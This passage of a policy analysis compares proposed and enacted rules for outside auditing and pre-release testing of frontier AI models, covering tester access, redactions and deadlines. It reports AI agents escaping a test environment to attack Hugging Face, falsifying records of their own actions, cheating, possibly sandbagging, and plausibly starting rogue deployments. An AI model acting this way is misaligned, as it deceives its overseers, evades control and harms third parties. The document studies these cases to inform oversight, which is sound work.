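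Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, as in an ordinary commercial arrangement, with two restrictions. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, though the Act doesn't define "financial interest". The developer also "shall not condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results". The firm that offered Larkfield a five-day review would meet both restrictions.

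No state body approves the auditor. The firm must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety. The developer judges the firm's competence when it hires. The attorney general could presumably argue later that a review by an incompetent firm wasn't the audit the Act requires, but would have to go to court over what "demonstrated competence" means, and the phrase is vague.

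The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later. Developers must then retain an auditor each year, but the Act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so a developer that hired an auditor late in 2028 might not have a report to publish until 2029.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about the people who carry out audits and assessments, but neither law requires a frontier developer to hire them.

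AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct a covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that are "necessary for compliance with state law", so a firm that only measures what a model can do would probably not need to register.

To register, an auditor supplies its business details, any certifications, a description of its services and the standards it applies. The state must publish a statement that registration isn't an endorsement. The law also requires the auditor's report to the client to describe the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the auditor's access. In Larkfield's case, the auditor would have to report that it saw only the filtered model. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register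 and refer it to the attorney general.

SB 813 covers a narrower group, independent verification organisations, which are auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending an organisation, for instance over a conflict of interest. A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the outcome. It must report each year on changes in its funding that affect its independence.

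The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not require any developer "to engage an IVO or to undergo a covered AI audit". The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Under an earlier version, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly, a new commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and, separately, "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceeded them. The final law has no commission. Its working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, only help to identify standards. The legislature also dropped an earlier legal protection for certified developers, as successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

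The two California laws, the Illinois Act and Anthropic's proposal draw the line on conflicts of interest in different places:

| May the auditor... | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have a financial interest in the developer? | No | Not if it would reasonably be expected to impair independence | Only if it does not affect the auditor's judgement | No |
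| accept a fee that depends on the result? | No | No specific rule, but pay must be reasonable | No | No specific rule |
| audit its own earlier work for the developer? | No specific rule | No | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| let its staff negotiate for jobs with the developer? | No specific rule | Not while they are working on the audit | No specific rule | A cooling-off period is an option |
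| use people who recently worked for the developer? | Yes, but the report must disclose conflicts | Not within 12 months, if they had a material role in what the audit covers | No specific rule | Disclosure of employment is an option |

AB 1405 is the most detailed of the four, and the only one that expressly bans auditors from checking their own work, such as a safety framework they helped the developer write. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The signed law bars them from seeking one only until the audit ends.

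Under AB 1405, licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This is reasonable, because accounting firms have more experience with conflicts of interest than almost anyone. But it means the list in the table may not apply directly to the professional audit firms that Google's plan would rely on in its first phase.

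Lehane endorsed both bills for OpenAI on the day the governor signed them. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously supported some of the bills it was now backing, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI endorsed SB 813 but still prefers that Congress require independent technical assessments, because federal standards could settle the assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. The endorsement is therefore good evidence that OpenAI accepts a state designating assessors, but weaker evidence that it would accept a state requiring an assessment, which SB 813 doesn't do. OpenAI has gone further on compulsory compliance audits, supporting SB 315 and the independent audits in a bill under consideration in Massachusetts.

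### The auditor in the White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 commits each signatory to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Checking whether Larkfield's filters work as intended could involve real testing, such as attacking them for two weeks. But the company decides what the filters are intended to do. If Larkfield built them to stop casual users and they do, the evaluator can report that they are operating as intended, even though a determined biology student could get past them. The clause doesn't require the evaluator to judge whether the controls are strong enough for what the model can do.

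The accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will instead meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they will help write the standards their own auditors apply. Each company can choose its own audit firm, and the clause on auditors doesn't define "independent" or specify how often assessments take place.

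Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article on the accord's "giant loophole", asked who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the question is fair. California's register will provide a partial answer in 2029, but it covers only audits of controls needed to comply with state law. A company could commission an assessment under the accord that covers only controls it adopted voluntarily, and the assessor might never have to register.

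## What testers may see and what they may publish

Even a firm with no ties to Larkfield would have missed the virus instructions if Larkfield had shown it only the filtered model. California's law on AI auditors will require a registered auditor to report a gap in access like that. The report would warn readers, but it wouldn't get the auditor the unfiltered model. The terms of access and publication determine what a tester can find and who else learns of it. Where no statute sets these terms, the developer negotiates them with the tester.

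### What each level of access can reveal

At the lowest level of access, a tester uses the finished product as a customer would. This is the right way to find out whether filters hold, because they must be switched on to be tested. It reveals much less about what information the model contains, since a tester often can't tell a refusal from missing information.

This ambiguity was one of the urgent points in METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published the model's weights. METR asked OpenAI to report how often the model refused and to distinguish failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. OpenAI then published results for a version it had trained not to refuse.

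Developers commonly protect a model with separate filters that scan questions and answers, and also train the model itself to refuse some requests. Switching off the filters leaves the trained refusals in place, so a model described as "without safeguards" may still refuse requests. If legislators want testers to measure what a model can do, their bill should require access to a version with neither protection, as well as the version customers will get.

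A test result is only reliable if the model is trying. A model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose, and its wrong answers would look like any others. Testers check for this by reading the model's reasoning, which most frontier models write out before they answer, but developers often hide this text from customers or show them only a summary.

METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also caught many cases of the model cheating.

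A model's reasoning can also reveal its motive. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, study about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. A list of the files they took might have suggested theft. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, the agents had made small falsifications in the record of their own actions, which could have misled a tester who saw only that record and not the reasoning.

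Analysing a model's reasoning takes a lot of resources. Wijk and colleagues had to hand much of the work to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI raised the limits on how fast they could send queries. Even so, they were sometimes unsure what a passage meant. A statutory right to see reasoning should therefore include enough computing time to analyse it. Otherwise, a developer could hand over far more text than testers could analyse with an ordinary customer account.

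Testers can't learn some facts about a model from its output. If a developer has trained a model to keep its written reasoning presentable, for example, the reasoning will look fine and falsely reassure a tester. Testers can find out about such training only from the developer's records or staff. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Answers are weaker evidence than records, because a tester who sees no documents is relying on the company's word.

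Testers also need internal information to judge how a company uses its own models. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. That conclusion depends partly on how closely a company watches its agents, so no test of a released product could have produced it.

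Access to the weights is the deepest kind, because a tester who has them can retrain the model, run it without the developer watching and examine its internal calculations. Retraining tests matter most when a developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone could then retrain the model to be more dangerous. OpenAI ran such tests itself on gpt-oss-120b, covering biology, chemistry and hacking. METR reviewed a draft paper on the method, a description of the training data and transcripts from another retrained model. It made 17 recommendations but didn't run the experiments.

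For most purposes, a tester doesn't need a copy of the weights. The developer can retrain the model on its own computers, following the tester's instructions, so a bill could require tests that involve retraining without creating another copy that could be stolen.

Testers are even more limited when they can't run the model at all. The investigators at OpenAI couldn't query the internal model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) estimated that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The investigators could read what the agents had written but couldn't check whether the main model would behave the same way in slightly different situations.

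METR had asked for more. On 28 July, the day before the first visit to OpenAI, it published a list of what such investigations need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the list included interviews with staff, complete transcripts and the ability to run every model involved. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

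### What developers offer

CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first of these, which were memoranda of understanding. Under the May 2026 agreements, evaluators from across government may take part in the testing, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies.

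NIST's announcement summarised the May agreements but did not reproduce them. The summary does not mention reasoning or internal documents, or explain who decides what CAISI may publish. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, which describes a common practice rather than a requirement. Anyone who wants to copy the agreements' terms into a bill would need to ask CAISI for the signed text.

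In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made specific security improvements after CAISI and its British counterpart used this access for research and testing. NIST referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details, so the public account of what the government testers achieved came largely from the companies they had tested.

In its blueprint, OpenAI lists what CAISI should assess but not what it should receive. CAISI would assess a model's capabilities, the effectiveness of its safeguards and "the resulting risk profile of the deployed system". A thorough assessment would require both the filtered and the unfiltered model. But Larkfield could cite the words "deployed system" and offer only the filtered one, and CAISI would have no access clause to cite against it. Elsewhere in the blueprint, OpenAI proposes that federal agencies use only frontier systems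 that have undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and explicitly asks for tests of systems as deployed rather than of "the underlying model in isolation". That makes sense for an agency buying a product, but it would be a poor way to find out what a stolen model could do.

Anthropic is more specific. Its evaluator would receive:

- the unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report and system cards
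- access to the developer's most capable models
- "reasonable responses" to relevant questions about the models, their safeguards and the likelihood of catastrophe

The wording on models isn't limited to released ones, so on a plain reading it includes a more powerful model that the company uses only internally. It doesn't guarantee a version without safeguards, although Anthropic evidently expects some testers to have one, because another provision sets security duties for anyone who does. The list also omits raw reasoning. An evaluator could ask for it, and the two sides would then argue about what is reasonable. A drafter who adopts Anthropic's list should add a version without safeguards and raw reasoning by name, along with a minimum period of access.

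Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Anthropic committed to having them. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

METR has already done something similar on a small scale. Its *Updates* page lists two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking a company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. One METR employee did this at Anthropic (published in March 2026), and a METR employee and a Redwood employee did it at OpenAI (published in October). Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A permanent evaluator could also notice things that nobody would think to put in a document request, such as staff routinely skipping a safety check when a launch is close.

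An embedded evaluator who may see only what the host chooses is little better off than a visitor. A legislator who wants to rely on the September promises should ask each company which systems the evaluators can open, whether they can see discussions about releases, and whom they may tell if something looks wrong.

### Why developers want limits

Anthropic argues that a model that is safe to deploy is no longer safe if someone can steal or quietly copy it. A thief with the weights can retrain the model and run it without filters, and the developer can't take it back. Each additional copy gives thieves another chance to steal the weights.

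Trade secrets are harder to recognise. A developer may reasonably want to hide a model's size, design or training cost, since a rival could save months by learning what worked. A model's reasoning can also be valuable, because competitors can train their own models on it. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited how much reasoning the Hugging Face report could quote. But much of the best safety evidence is commercially sensitive, so if developers could withhold every trade secret, testers would have little to test.

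A tester's findings can be dangerous. If a report on Larkfield's model printed the questions that produced the virus instructions, together with the answers, it would give readers those instructions. The public needs to know that the model gave a beginner serious help with a difficult step, and testers can report this without naming the step.

These are mostly reasons to control what testers publish and how they store the material they see. They are weaker reasons to stop testers from seeing it at all, particularly if testers can work on the developer's premises.

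### The tester's own security

METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that show testers can be targets for attackers. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up about $600,000 worth of usage over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally involve very heavy use and because the developer had provided free access with no spending limit.

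In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. At about the same time, a flaw in one of its public services exposed some unpublished test data, including sensitive models' output, which METR had put in the wrong database. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes that the hackers never found it and that nobody took the sensitive data.

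The damage was limited partly because METR handles secrets separately according to their sensitivity. It treats keys to unreleased models, hidden reasoning and models without safeguards as more sensitive than keys to public models, and information about model designs, training, release dates and internal incidents as more sensitive still. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a related system of six confidentiality levels, which reduces the risk from insiders by limiting who knows what. If the key stolen in March had given access to a model without safeguards, the thieves could have used that model for three weeks.

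METR had hired a security lead by the end of July 2026, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. A new firm entering the market to meet demand created by a new statute would probably have less money and experience.

A tester also has to stop the model from escaping the test environment. The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own evaluation of hacking ability. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined the attack. An outside tester who runs a similar test with the safeguards off faces the same danger, and its computers may be less closely monitored. METR's initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that any agents hacked third parties.

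Anthropic would require evaluators with privileged access to maintain protections "commensurate with the sensitivity of that access". The rule is sensible, but it matters who applies it. If Larkfield decides whether an evaluator is secure enough, it can reject a firm that asks for the unfiltered model and hire one that doesn't. A government agency could instead publish a security standard for each level of access. Firms that met the standard would be entitled to that access, and those that fell short could work on Larkfield's premises. The statute should also require testers to report their own breaches promptly. METR told the AI company involved about the March theft, and the agency should be told about such incidents too.

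### Who decides what to remove

OpenAI's blueprint would let developers make "appropriate redactions" to their safety frameworks and transparency reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. The first two have fairly clear purposes, but "proprietary information" is much broader and could cover almost anything a company has written but not published, including an embarrassing test result.

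Khan calls these "categories broad enough to absorb almost anything". Larkfield would write both the framework and the report and decide what to leave out, and Khan points out that the annual compliance audit wouldn't check whether the published report is complete.

The rule for CAISI's evaluations has a similar weakness. OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to disclose the findings and how they responded, but it doesn't provide for CAISI to publish its own report. If CAISI found that Larkfield's model helps beginners grow a virus, Larkfield might announce that CAISI had "identified opportunities to strengthen biological safeguards" and that it had acted on them. That may be true, but nobody outside could tell how serious the finding was.

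Anthropic proposes narrower grounds for redaction. A developer could remove trade secrets, information whose disclosure would materially harm public safety, model security or national security, and anything the law requires it to withhold. It could remove only as much as necessary and would have to note the nature of each redaction. Anthropic also proposes that people who read the public version of the developer's risk report should reach overall conclusions about the level of risk similar to those of people with access to everything.

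The evaluator would read the full version and publish a view on "the appropriateness and materiality of any redactions". It could not disclose confidential information, and Anthropic's examples include intellectual property, national security matters and details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. It could generally publish anything else, including complaints about the developer's behavior during the review.

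That freedom depends on the definition of "confidential". Anthropic gives examples rather than a definition, and an ordinary commercial contract might treat everything the developer hands over as confidential unless marked otherwise. An evaluator under such a contract could write that a redaction was unjustified but couldn't reveal the redacted material. A statute can prevent this by defining which categories of information are confidential and overriding any contract that covers more.

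### What METR's contracts have allowed

METR's published accounts of its agreements show what developers have asked for in practice. METR reviewed gpt-oss in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement that required it to submit its post about the review to OpenAI "for review and approval". Its report on GPT-5 went through a similar process. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what was removed from the GPT-5 report: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that the removals didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document that wasn't meant as formal oversight.

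METR got better terms for the four-company report in 2026. No company had a right to approve publication, and METR sent them a courtesy draft a week beforehand to notify them. Each company could still redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR flagged these removals only where it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective.

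The companies could also leave silently at any point before approving the use of their information. If one had dropped out because it disliked how its assessment was going, METR's readers might never have known it had taken part. This clause may have been necessary to get four competitors to join a voluntary pilot, but in a legal mandate it would let any developer escape a bad report.

For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to a statement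 at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

| METR's work | Could the company stop publication? | What could it remove? | What did METR tell readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of gpt-oss, 2025 | Yes, its approval was necessary | The agreement gave it review of the whole post | That the review happened, and the one material edit |
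| Report on four companies, 2026 | No, but each could withdraw silently before approving use of its information | Non-public information about itself | Removals that METR considered highly relevant |
| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | The published terms mention no general veto | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | A summary statement, and descriptions agreed with OpenAI |

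Some readers thought the terms of the Hugging Face investigation were far too restrictive. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation*, one wrote that OpenAI had broad editorial control and that nobody should call the result independent. Others answered that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when their first sets of data proved inadequate. The investigators praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

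The published report contains details that are uncomfortable for OpenAI, so the company evidently didn't use its right to redact to hide the main facts. The limits on scope probably kept more from the public than redaction did. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and answered seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour between late June and 13 July. They could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread or whether OpenAI's own investigation was any good. OpenAI has said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. Both facts fell outside the agreed scope.

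OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the independent report. The independent investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's account in advance and had no mandate to check it, so their report doesn't verify it.

METR acknowledges pressures that don't come from contract terms. In the four-company report, it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. During the Hugging Face investigation, its staff were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in next time. They stand by their conclusions, but anyone who depends on an invitation has a reason to be tactful, even without taking a fee.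 A legal duty to admit testers would remove some of that pressure, as long as the developer couldn't switch to a more lenient tester.

### The edit to the gpt-oss review

The one material edit that OpenAI requested in 2025 shows how much a small redaction can hide. OpenAI had to decide whether a malicious user could retrain gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability, the level at which its framework treats a model as seriously dangerous. METR asked OpenAI to state clearly what score, on which tests, would count as High.

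OpenAI replied that it used a holistic process that took into account test results, possible threats and available safeguards. METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper on the experiments. This time OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning limits set in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them.

METR had also seen an early draft of the paper. In describing how OpenAI had responded to the request for criteria, METR mentioned differences between that draft and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers the contents of unpublished drafts confidential. METR did so and disclosed the edit in a footnote.

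The footnote shows that METR thought the differences worth mentioning in a passage about danger thresholds, but it doesn't describe them. OpenAI may have removed a rough, unchecked figure, cut a criterion that the model came close to meeting, or only reworded a paragraph. Researchers have a good reason to keep drafts private, since they would write less candidly if every abandoned sentence might be quoted against them. METR says its conclusions didn't change, and there is no reason to doubt it. Still, one of the most important things an outside reviewer can find out is whether a company moved a safety limit after seeing its results.

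Under a rule as broad as the one in OpenAI's blueprint, an unpublished draft would almost certainly count as proprietary information. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would have a better argument for publishing, because a change to a danger threshold isn't a detail of architecture, cost or size, and it could be a legitimate concern about the developer's report. The developer would answer that the draft was confidential. The evaluator could criticise the redaction in public, but the Framework names nobody to settle the dispute.

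### Filing the full text with a regulator

Khan proposes that a regulator receive a confidential, unredacted version of each developer's transparency report, so that it can check whether the public version is complete. She adds that someone should decide disputes over redactions, and that the law should specify what a report must contain, how often it is due and where the developer files it. Without the list of required contents, a developer could omit awkward information from both versions instead of redacting it.

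The same remedy would work for reports by outside testers. In the gpt-oss case, a regulator would have received METR's original reference to the differences between the early draft and the published paper. The regulator could have asked OpenAI why the text had changed while keeping the draft private.

The tester should file its report directly with the regulator on the day the developer receives it. If the developer files it instead, the regulator may get a version already revised in response to comments on emphasis and tone. The contract between the tester and the developer must not forbid direct filing. Anthropic proposes banning contractual restrictions on good-faith reports of safety concerns to the government, and describes the provision as protecting employees and contractors. A bill should also name outside evaluators, so that their protection doesn't depend on whether they count as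 contractors.

Filing has drawbacks. The regulator would hold every developer's secrets and would need security strong enough to protect them. Companies would also worry about public-records requests. Anthropic already proposes to exempt incident reports from public-records laws, and a legislature could extend the exemption to unredacted test reports. The regulator would also need people who can understand the reports. OpenAI would send the findings of its certified assessors to CAISI, which has some people with that expertise, but CAISI as OpenAI describes it would advise and evaluate rather than rule on disputes. A bill would have to give CAISI or another agency the power to rule on them.

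Whoever decides disputes could use Anthropic's test and ask whether a reader of the public version would reach roughly the same conclusion about risk as a reader of the full one. Larkfield's summary would fail because the company, citing security, cut its evaluator's remark that one odd reply deserved another week's work. That remark contains no biology. An official with the full report could let Larkfield withhold the question and the reply, but require it to publish that its evaluator had run out of time while looking into a possible biological risk.

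## When a test is due and what happens if it runs late

Larkfield gave its evaluator only five days, so the evaluator ran out of time. A statute could guarantee evaluators four weeks, but that would do little good if the duty to test hadn't started yet, or if Larkfield could release the model anyway once the four weeks were up.

### When the duty begins

Under the blueprint, CAISI's pre-release evaluation becomes compulsory only once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". OpenAI doesn't specify who would decide that CAISI has reached that point. If a bill doesn't either, the Commerce Secretary could delay the decision indefinitely, or a developer could argue in court that CAISI isn't ready.

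Some condition of this kind makes sense because a tester that starts before it is ready will produce shallow reports or a long queue. But Khan points out that the blueprint's requirements depend on one another, and some of the early steps, such as agreeing on how to measure the risks, could take years. She cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. A testing duty that depends on an agency finishing its preparations could be delayed as long.

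Hassabis's compulsory stage would begin once the assessment protocol "is shown to be effective and robust", but he doesn't say who would judge this. Anthropic's six-month deadline for engaging an evaluator has no such condition.

A bill could combine the two approaches by setting a start date two years away and letting an official outside the Commerce Department, such as the head of Congress's audit office, postpone it once. The postponement would last a fixed period, and the official would have to publish the reasons for it.

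### The executive order's 30 days

The federal government already has a voluntary review period, which President Trump created in an executive order dated 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". These partners get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

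The government's 30 days therefore come before the first release to partners, which may be well before the public gets the model. News reports often shorten this to "30 days before release". The difference between partner and public release matters because developers now tend to release their most capable models in stages. OpenAI's blueprint requires the evaluation "before public release", so Larkfield could give its model to 200 business customers, call this a limited preview and argue that no evaluation is due yet. A bill can prevent this by defining release as any access by people outside the company, except for testing.

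The executive order's "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so access for two days would fit its wording. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order doesn't address late reviews and hardly needs to, because a developer that has volunteered for a review can still release its model at any time. The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

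The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". Larkfield's model might never be covered if it is mediocre at hacking, however much it helps people grow viruses.

### The framework the White House kept to itself

The order gave officials 60 days to design a framework with the practical details. They had finished by early August, but three sources said the White House didn't plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Officials presented it to selected companies but didn't let them scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that even these companies were essentially relying on memory.

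Outsiders therefore know about the framework from people who attended the meetings or heard about them afterwards. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

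The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Testing late can do the most harm with these models, because the developer can't take the weights back if the test finds something dangerous. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering including open models.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers then see nearly the same model that customers will get, but the developer has little time to fix any problems they find. Testing an early version leaves more time for fixes, though further training may make the results out of date. A bill could require both access to an early version and a short check of the final one.

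The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive", but outsiders can't tell how long the reviewers had the model.

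In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts that some details of the evaluations should be secret but sees no justification for hiding the criteria or the definition of a covered model. His argument is even stronger for the timing rules, since an attacker would learn nothing useful from knowing how long a review lasts or what happens if it runs late.

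### Later versions of a tested model

Developers update their models often, and fully evaluating every small update would use up the testers' time. OpenAI wants "clear thresholds" for when a later version needs another evaluation, but it doesn't propose any in its blueprint.

Anthropic's rule for system cards is a useful starting point. A developer would have to publish a card when it releases a model that is materially more capable in one of the four risk categories than any it has released before, or one that has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. Anthropic doesn't apply this rule to outside evaluations, but a bill could. The safeguards condition is especially valuable because removing a filter can make a model more dangerous without changing its capabilities.

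Whether a test is due also depends on which earlier version the law uses for comparison. Suppose Larkfield's tested model scores 40% on a set of virology problems, and a gain of 10 percentage points requires another test. Larkfield then releases versions that score 48%, 56% and 64%. Each is 8 points better than the one before, so if the law compares each version with the last one released, none of the three needs a test. If the law compares it with the last one *tested*, the version at 56% needs a test. Larkfield would probably measure these scores itself, so the tester should be able to check them.

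Hassabis wants the standards body to adjust its benchmark thresholds as AI capabilities advance. If the thresholds rise with the best models, a new model as dangerous as last year's best could fall below them and go untested. Fixing the threshold at a set level of danger would avoid this, but it would cover more models each year.

### Models used only inside the company

A requirement to test before release doesn't cover models that a company never releases, and it lets a company use a model internally for months before testing it. The model mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face was an internal one at OpenAI, so a deadline tied to public release wouldn't have triggered a test in time.

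| Text | What triggers an outside review | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, blueprint | Public release, for CAISI's evaluation | Periodic assessments by certified organisations |
| Anthropic, Framework | No single event; the developer must "regularly engage" an evaluator | The developer's risk report must cover them if they are substantially riskier than the models it offers outside |
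| Hassabis, essay | Release | Not mentioned |
| The White House, June order | Planned release to trusted partners, if the developer volunteers | A developer may ask whether a model under development is covered, but the access period depends on a planned release |

The blueprint doesn't specify how often OpenAI's periodic assessments would happen, so a company could start using a new model just after one assessment and stop using it before the next. Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports leave a similar gap.

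Incident reporting doesn't reliably cover models before their release. OpenAI's proposal would require companies to report critical incidents "involving deployed models", which may leave out a model that escapes during training. Axios reported that the White House framework also had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that a model causes before its release.

Signatories to the accord of 29 September promised internal controls to monitor models during both training and deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But the accord is voluntary and doesn't require an outside test before a company starts using a model internally.

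A bill could require a developer to notify the tester when a model that meets the threshold goes to staff beyond the team that built it, or starts working as an agent with access to the company's own code. The testing period would begin then, whether or not the company planned to release the model. A bill can't sensibly require a finished test before any internal use, since a developer has to run a model to find out what it can do.

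### Why developers want a deadline

An open-ended review can keep a product off the market as effectively as a ban, without any official having to justify one. In June, OpenAI put off the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* quotes the company as expecting broader availability "in the coming weeks". Altman said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI cautioned that this level of government access and oversight should not become permanent.

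Delay can also hurt the people who protect computer systems. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* argues that defenders of government, infrastructure and businesses must have the best tools when they need them, and that a predictable process would prevent reviews from becoming an "unpredictable bottleneck". This argument is serious when applied to models that find security flaws, because attackers may already have similar tools. The executive order partly addresses it by letting trusted partners have a model before the public does. The argument is weaker for a model that helps people grow viruses, because defenders gain much less from having one a month earlier.

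A mandatory wait can also delay a safety fix. If Larkfield discovers that its released model explains how to grow a virus, it may train a new version that refuses. A rule that every new version must wait 30 days would leave the faulty one in use for another month. A bill can solve this by letting developers release a version immediately and have it tested afterwards if it only strengthens safeguards. The exception shouldn't cover a version that is also more capable, because developers could then avoid the wait by adding a small safety fix to any upgrade.

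### What happens when the tester is late

OpenAI wants a deadline in the statute, but its blueprint doesn't specify a number of days. Under its proposal, if CAISI misses the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer may release the model without penalty. The rule for what a developer may do if the tester hasn't finished on time is the deadline default.

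As a hypothetical example, suppose five developers each release six models a year that need a test, and CAISI has two teams to do the 30 tests. If a proper test takes one team four weeks, about as long as METR had with GPT-5, and no test is cut short, the two teams can do at most 26 tests a year, even without holidays. At least four models a year would go out untested.

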